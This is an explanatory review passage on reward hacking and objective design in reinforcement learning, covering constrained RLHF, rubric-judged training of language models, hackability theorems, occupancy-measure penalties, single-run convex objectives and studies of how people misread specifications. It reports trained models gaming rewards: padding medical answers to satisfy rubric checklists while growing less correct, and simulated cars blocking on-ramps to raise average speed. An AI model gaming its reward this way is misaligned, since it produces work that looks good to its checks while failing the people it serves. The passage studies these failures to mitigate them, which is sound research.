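Rescaling can also undo a weight the designer chose. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents that received a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Over a whole episode, these extra rewards largely cancel, as in potential-based shaping. But the software compared rewards from single steps, where the extra rewards don't cancel, and divided by the spread of the rewards. If an agent keeps failing its main task, only the extra reward varies, so dividing by the spread scales it up to full strength, however small its coefficient. Training collapsed at every setting across a tenfold range of coefficients.

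### Limits on each reward

Earlier work handled several rewards by setting a target for each. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other measures of vocabulary and variety.

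The researchers first trained models on one reward at a time. As the reward kept increasing, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the turning point the proxy point, because beyond it the reward stops being a useful proxy. The two rewards affect each other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs and used the reward values at its peak as the two targets. These values differed from the turning points found for each reward separately.

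The constrained method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while bringing each reward to its target. As in the cleaning-robot example, it uses Lagrange multipliers, which it adjusts during training. In the most successful version, each reward must equal its target, so a multiplier can become negative and push down a reward that has gone too high. When another version required each reward only to reach at least its target, the intent reward rose past its proxy point and the final evaluation score was slightly lower.

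Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over as many runs as they used to find the proxy points. In runs three times as long, the version with exact targets also remained more stable than training with fixed weights. But setting the targets 10% too low or too high reduced the evaluation score.

The method prevents over-optimisation only if someone can measure the true objective well enough to find the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this. They developed a version that searches for the targets in a single run, but it still needs the evaluation score. They tested only one task, with two rewards.

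Later researchers have used simpler versions of the idea. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented it as a comparison method with a single learned reward model, and used a stronger "gold" model to find the turning point. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed the multipliers in advance, which turns the objective back into a single weighted reward, as in Osei's experiment.

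### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, no program can check whether an answer is right. Many researchers now use a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that models often game rewards because a single number compresses too much, and that rubrics and multi-dimensional signals narrow the loopholes.

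Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often models earn credit they don't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

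| Training judge | Agreement with the panel | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

They analysed 53,447 of these errors. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Both judges made the three kinds of error in similar proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many errors in total.

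A better judge reduces these faults in the labels but doesn't fix the rubric. The panel compared the original model's answers with its answers after medical training with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

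Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "presence" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and each setting had only one training run. But it fits a weakness of the cleaning robot's cost signal, since a designer can list what an answer should contain much more easily than every way it could go wrong.

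### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether summing rewards was itself at fault by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, the score on separate criteria written by physicians (such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care), fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

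When the reward is a sum over criteria, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about urgent care, and is much easier to write. The study confirmed this without any training, by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. It compared the sum with two alternatives. One put the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups. The other, ProRubric, also rewrote each group and added a "failure clause" that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

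| Edit | Sum | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase alone changed the rewards by about one point, so the smallest figures mean little. If the effects are additive, deleting the key advice and naming one more item would gain 6.4 points under the sum and nothing under ProRubric.

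In training, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. This is the most direct evidence on whether separate scores reduce gaming, and in medicine they made it worse. The judge still had the checklist when it gave a single score, so the result doesn't show how a reward model without a rubric would have done. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, which suggests length alone was not the cause.

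ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because ProRubric still adds up the scores from its two to five groups, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

All-or-nothing groups also give less guidance to a model that is far from meeting them, as the true-or-false monitors did for the pendulum. Suppose a group of four criteria earns four points if the model meets them all and nothing otherwise, whereas a sum would give one point for each. If the model meets each of three criteria half the time, independently, learning to meet the fourth adds only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 points on average. If it meets each of the three 90% of the time, the gain is 2.9 points. The reward therefore encourages a model to finish a nearly complete group but does little to help it start one.

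The damage appeared in only some domains. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in creative writing. In science, one judge strongly favoured the trained model and the other the untrained one.

Other papers try to fix different parts of the process. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs to check criteria where possible and shows the judge only the evidence it needs, which leaves fewer chances to mislead the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so the model can't keep adapting to the same list, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

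## Objectives on how often states are visited

Training a model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score while its answers got worse. If the proxy and the true objective are both ordinary rewards, a designer can rule out such reversals across all policies only if the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. This restriction need not apply to nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state. One such function has reduced gaming in experiments without requiring designers to list the exploits. But the occupancy measure averages over runs, so an agent can meet such an objective and still fail in many of them.

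### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. When one is the proxy and the other is the true reward, this means a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score.

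Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner assigns a value to each room, and so does the proxy:

| Owner's values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

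The proxy in the first row ignores the kitchen, but this does no harm if the robot cleans each room either every day or never. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the owner's objective. Cleaning the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's objective. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

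Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Their theorem sets aside two uninteresting cases: trivial rewards, which give every policy the same score, and equivalent rewards, which rank all the policies in the same order. They show that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

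The set of all stationary policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies whose score is within any positive margin of the best and the set of policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in each state. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by assuming that training will produce a good policy or a nearly deterministic one.

The proof relies on the score being linear in the occupancy measure. Each policy corresponds to a point in the space of possible occupancies, and each reward gives the direction in which its score rises fastest. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one score and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies fills a solid region of this space. The step therefore leads to another policy in the set, which makes the rewards hackable. If the rewards point in the same direction, they rank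 all policies in the same order.

For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, the result is the opposite. For any reward R₁, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. Gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every preference, produces such a reward along the way. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that no longer distinguishes some policies but has not reversed any preference.

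*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this argument. If the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on a single line, every pair of policies ties at the same moment and the resulting reward is trivial. The finite result therefore also requires that the occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to a reward that captures people's broader values. They also call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy reward and a true reward as a hackable pair even if the only problem is some policy with a low proxy score and a very high true score, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A pair can also be hackable without training finding the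 bad policy.

### A threshold escapes the theorem

Skalse and colleagues consider only Markov rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem that compares two models of an environment instead of two rewards, without relying on linearity. Its proof uses the fact that expected return is an analytic function of the policy. Analyticity is a strong form of smoothness that prevents a function from being flat in one region and sloped in another.

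Thresholds do not have this property. Neither paper discusses them, but this follows from the papers' definitions. Let J(π) be the true score of policy π, and let the proxy be 1 if J(π) ≥ c and 0 otherwise, where some policies reach c and others do not.

- The proxy is unhackable. If it prefers π to π′, then J(π) ≥ c > J(π′), so the true objective prefers π too.
- It is non-trivial, because some policies pass and others fail.
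- It is not equivalent to the true objective, because all passing policies tie, whatever their true scores.

The theorem on Markov rewards therefore doesn't carry over to objectives in general. Any function of the true score J that never decreases as J rises is an unhackable proxy. One example is a proxy that equals J up to the limit c and is constant above it. This proxy is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, and it gives partial credit to policies below the limit.

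However, the same threshold is hackable again when applied to a different reward. Suppose a designer requires a score of at least c on a reward P that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, with c strictly between the lowest and highest possible scores on P. Unless P and the true reward are exact opposites, the policies that score exactly c on P do not all have the same true score, because the two rewards point in different directions. If the better of two such policies is changed slightly so that its score on P falls just below c, it fails while the worse one still passes. If P and the true reward are exact opposites, every policy that passes is worse than every policy that fails.

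The cleaning robot gives an example. The proxy again ignores the kitchen:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Passes "proxy at least 1" | Passes "true at least 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic every day | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Attic nine days in ten, kitchen every day | 0.9 | 1.9 | No | Yes |

The richer form therefore helps only designers who already have the right quantity. Designers with the wrong quantity can still use a threshold if they know the size of the error. In Osei's cleaning grid, the true reward was at least the proxy minus K, provided that every exploit was on the list. A proxy threshold of c + K would then guarantee a true reward of at least c, but the proxy could still rank policies above that minimum in the wrong order.

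An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can go wrong even with the right reward, because the occupancy measure depends on the transition probabilities as well as the policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far such a model can mislead the agent. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, scores run from 0 to 10. If one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in the real environment, the two margins can't both exceed about 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.99, scores run from 0 to 100, and this limit rises to almost 50. The bound is tight, so there are environments in which the disagreement is that large.

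### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match their goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It depends only on whether the final policy is worse than the reference, not on whether the proxy ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

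In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer wants to reduce total commuting time and uses average speed as the proxy, since higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which let cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

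Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the exploit occurs in states the reference policy rarely reaches. The remedy is to penalise a policy for spending its time differently from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state and action, its share of the new policy's discounted visits is divided by its share of the reference policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If an activity takes up 1% of the reference policy's visits and 50% of the new policy's, and the remaining visits keep their old proportions, χ² is about 24.

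They prove this lower bound on the improvement in the true score:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Scores here are averages per step, and each score's improvement over the reference policy is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy score has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true score has improved by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true score may have fallen.

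Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise

proxy score − λ√χ²

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. This objective is a curved function of the occupancy measure, and the designer doesn't have to know the exploits in advance. In the cleaning grid, for instance, if the reference policy rarely swept dirt into the hallway, a χ² penalty would discourage sweeping even if nobody had thought of it. Laidlaw and colleagues object to constraints for a related reason, which is that they shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

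### Penalties on actions and on visits

Engineers who train language models penalise departures from a reference model, but they usually compare action probabilities instead of occupancy measures. Over a long run, small differences in actions can greatly change where the agent ends up. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state it can't leave, it has a 63% chance of being there after 100 steps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound like theirs.

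The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of departure from the reference policy, also penalises unusual behaviour less severely than χ² does. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of visits, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. For behaviour that is 50 times as common as under the reference policy, KL averages in a value of 3.9 and χ² a value of 50.

The occupancy penalty is harder to compute because an algorithm can't get the frequency of state visits directly from the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two visit frequencies. They then subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward at each step.

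They tested the penalties in five environments:

- the traffic simulation;
- a pandemic simulation in which the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits some political costs;
- the diabetes simulation;
- a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward;
- a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered.

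The table gives the median true score over five training runs. Higher scores are better, and traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
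| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy made the true score worse than the reference policy's in all five environments. Both penalties prevented this, and the penalty on visits did better in every environment. The chatbot makes a single decision per prompt, so penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent for it, and the comparison is only between KL and χ². The difference between those two is smaller than the spread across KL training runs.

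In traffic and diabetes, the χ² penalty on visits closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%. The benefit also depends on what counts as a visit. The figures above count states together with actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted only states, the χ² penalty scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either penalty on actions.

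The table also shows each type of penalty at the strength that did best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on visits seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would do less harm.

### What the reference policy has to provide

The bound requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated over the reference policy's visits, and the designer needs an estimate of this correlation, r, to set the penalty. Estimating r requires some measurement of the true reward, perhaps from people who rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The reference policy must also at least occasionally visit everything the new policy visits, because otherwise χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

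The reference policy should also be acceptable, because the bound only compares the new policy with it. Suppose the reference robot in the cleaning grid often covered dirt with a rug. The correlation between the sensor count and the true reward would be lower, but a new policy could cover dirt just as often without penalty. A new policy can also improve on a poor reference policy and still be poor.

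The penalty applies equally to new exploits and new ways of doing the job well. This may explain the small gain in the pandemic simulation, where the policy trained on the true reward did far better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the penalty rules out any improvement, the agent's best option under this objective is to copy the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

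### Limits that hold only on average

An occupancy measure gives the expected number of visits, so it doesn't show how the visits are spread over different runs. This leaves a loophole in cost limits. Suppose a designer wants a household robot to break no more than one plate per run, and sets a limit of 1 on the expected number of broken plates. Three robots all meet the limit:

| Plates broken | Expected number | Runs with more than one | Average over the worst tenth of runs |
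|---|---|---|---|
| One in every run | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| None in half the runs, two in the others | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| None in 99 runs out of 100, a hundred in the other | 1 | 1% | 10 |

If the robots otherwise spend their time the same way, and the state doesn't record how many plates are already broken, all three can have the same occupancy measure, and then a curved function of it can't distinguish them either. The same problem arose with the storeroom robot that tosses one coin at the start.

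The designer can close this loophole by adding memory, in the form of a counter with three values (none, one, and two or more), and applying a penalty of 1 when the second plate breaks. The expected penalty is the probability that the robot breaks a second plate in a run, which is 0, 0.5 and 0.01 for the three robots. Limiting it to 0 excludes the second and third. A designer who can tolerate an occasional second plate but not a disaster could instead limit the average over the worst tenth of runs, as in the last column, a kind of measure economists call conditional value at risk.

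### Objectives for a single run

Curved objectives are affected in a further way, because averaging before applying the curve gives a different result from averaging afterwards. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied this difference. Convex reinforcement learning covers objectives F on the share of time an agent spends in each state. For example, F can reward an agent for exploring all states evenly, or for dividing its time as a human expert does. The usual method averages the shares over infinitely many runs and then applies F:

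F(average of d)

Here d stands for the shares of time in one run. A designer who will use the agent only once cares about the average result of a single run instead:

average of F(d)

For an ordinary reward, F is linear and the two are equal. For a curved F, they generally differ.

Suppose an inspection robot has six steps to divide equally among three rooms in a row. It starts in the middle room, which it has to leave at the next step. From either end room, it can stay or return to the middle. The robot has no memory, so it goes left or right from the middle with equal probability and leaves an end room with probability 0.31 at each step. Averaged over many runs, it spends a third of its time in each room, so it gets the top score from any F that rewards an even division. But only about 7% of its runs are evenly divided. In about 23%, it enters an end room and stays there for the rest of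 the run.

A robot with memory can divide its time evenly in every run by following the sequence middle, left, left, middle, right, right. The averaged objective gives both robots the same score.

Mutti and colleagues compared the best policies for the two objectives in three small problems. In each problem, they judged both policies by their results in single runs:

- **Exploration.** The agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The single-run policy always succeeded. The policy for the averaged objective chose at random in all three states and sometimes failed.
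- **Investment.** The agent chose between safe and risky assets over five steps, and the objective was its average return in the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-run policy did much better because it took account of what had happened so far in the run.
- **Imitation.** The agent had 12 steps to match an expert who spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-run policy matched the expert exactly, whereas the other sometimes did not.

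The paper also proves an upper limit on how much a designer can lose by using the averaged objective. This limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs over which the designer will judge the agent, so it is ten times smaller with 100 times as many runs. The loss can be most serious for a robot that trains over many simulated runs and then has to succeed in a single real run.

### The repair and its cost

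The fix is to let the agent's choices depend on everything that has happened in the run. Mutti and colleagues treat each possible history as a separate state and give a single reward, F(d), at the end. Like a reward machine, this restores an ordinary reward problem, and the best policy doesn't need any randomness. But a reward machine for a simple task needs only a few states, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three states, there are up to 729 sequences of six steps and 531,441 of 12.

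Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. They also show that an agent can learn the objective from a reasonable amount of data, but only if it has a solver for this hard problem. Exploiting the loophole in the averaged objective does not require solving a problem this hard, because a policy without memory is enough.

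The number of runs can also change which policy is best. Suppose a designer sends out several identical robots that can't communicate and judges how evenly they cover a building together. If their policy is deterministic and the building responds predictably, they all go to the same places. Mutti and colleagues give an example in which the best policy has to choose at random so that the robots spread out.

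Mutti and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the difference between the two objectives fades when runs never end. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the difference can remain. For example, a robot that chooses one of two rooms by coin toss and then stays there forever divides its time evenly on average, but spends each run in only one room.

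The single-run approach corrects one of the squared objective's odd scores in the storeroom example. The robot that tosses one coin at the start and then keeps to a good arrangement scored 0 under the averaged version. Squaring the difference within each run and then averaging gives this robot 100, the same as the two good deterministic policies. The robot that tosses a coin at every stop gets about 5.3.

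However, Mutti and colleagues point out that the single-run objective, though better at ranking runs, can't express some rankings of policies that the averaged one can. Suppose a hospital robot can visit only one of two wards per day, and the designer wants it to serve both wards equally over a year. If each day is a separate run, a robot that chooses by tossing a coin scores the average of the two wards' single-run scores, so it can never score higher than a robot that visits the better-scoring ward every day. The averaged objective can rank the coin-tossing robot higher, as the designer intended.

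## Whether people can check a rich objective

If people can read a formula and see what it permits, designers could find many loopholes before training begins. Experiments so far have given little evidence that people can do this. But experts also make serious mistakes when they write ordinary rewards, and programs can check a formula in ways that they can't check a list of reward values.

### Judging what a specification allows

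In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic specifications were easy for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, so Siu and colleagues tested it themselves. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that puts limits on measured quantities over stated periods, such as "always, from step 0 to step 10, x is less than 3".

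The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups that work on formal specifications. Each judged 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants chose between three answers:

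- the specification is valid;
- it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The last answer describes a loophole. Suppose a robot's specification reads "eventually, from step 0 to step 20, be at the flag, and eventually, from step 0 to step 30, be at home". If the robot starts at home, it satisfies the second part before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there.

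Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. This is risky for a designer, because a training algorithm may settle on any plan that the specification allows.

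Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text but were no more accurate with it. Length and nesting made no significant difference to accuracy either, though all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little; its correlation with score was 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

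### Asking people to show their work

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people judge specifications better after working through examples. Its 55 participants, mostly from the same volunteer pool, each judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

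Some participants had to draw routes on the grid before answering. They needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked each route and rejected those that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specification only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
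| Drew routes, without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because the earlier participants chose from three answers. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

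The routes people drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. One losing route proves that a specification is faulty, but drawing three winning routes doesn't rule out that it also allows a losing one. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Yet when the specification was faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They missed the loophole even though they understood the rules well enough to follow them.

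One participant took a different approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If no route allowed that, the participant checked whether the robot could run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program generate runs that only just satisfy the specification. Their study covered one session, and only seven participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above the midpoint of the scale, so it provides little evidence about experienced engineers.

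A defender of logic could object that a program could have answered every question in both experiments, because winning the game was itself a precise condition. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task could be treated this way. They needed a precise condition to mark the answers, and used it as a stand-in for wishes such as "complete the task safely", which are much harder to formalise. If the designer's intention exists only in the designer's head, a person has to judge.

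### Reading and writing LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who already knew some LTL. A first survey of 90 students supplied material for three later ones, in which participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
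|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, interviewed as they worked | 24% | 47% |

Every group made about twice as many mistakes writing formulas as reading them. Mistakes in writing also do the most damage, because a solver or training algorithm will apply whatever formula it receives.

One formula that several people misread describes a red light:

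G(red → (X not red and X X red))

The formula means "whenever the light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that". These readers said that the light blinks forever, but the formula requires nothing until the light first comes on. It accepts a run that goes on, off, on, off and so on, but also one where the light stays off for 1,000 steps before it starts blinking, and one where it never comes on. An agent with this formula as its objective could satisfy it by leaving the light off, which is vacuous satisfaction.

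A common writing error would affect the formula for the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, (not p) U (p and X G not p). Many people write this instead:

F(p and X G not p)

The formula requires a visit to the station with no visits after it, which looks right, but "eventually" can refer to any visit, including the last of many. A car that stops at the station five times and then stays away therefore satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues found this kind of error among 15 students and two formal-methods researchers, as well as in a robotics paper.

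Even a careful study of such errors can contain one. Greenman and colleagues report that participants often wrote (G red) U (not red), with an unnecessary "always" (G), and describe the formula as unsatisfiable. But under the standard definition, any run in which the red light is off at the first step satisfies it, because "until" (U) requires its first part to hold only at steps before the second part becomes true, and here there are none.

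Participants were also less reliable at spotting failures than successes. Siu and colleagues found the same tendency to say yes when they reanalysed the questions that asked whether a given run satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later extended the surveys to a version of the logic for finite runs and again found mistakes among experts, as they report in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) turned the findings into a tutoring program, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

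### Experts who wrote rewards

These results would count against logic only if people did better with ordinary rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small task. An agent on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another, should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it has to return to the water to drink.

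The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants also rewarded or penalised other things, such as thirst.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. The rewards led to the intended behaviour 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to express the task in at least some layouts, even though they had an hour to work on it and could train agents to test their ideas.

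One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that thirst was worse than hunger, and that having both was worst of all:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps from the water. The agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there, about 1 per step for roughly ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the thirsty walk back. Even a successful trip averages about 0.1 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water, and the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty on only 39% (0.9⁹) of attempts.

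Each of the four numbers looks sensible by itself, as the rules of the parcel-dropping delivery machine did. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Like the people who looked for one winning plan, they checked the parts of the objective without working out all the behavior it would reward.

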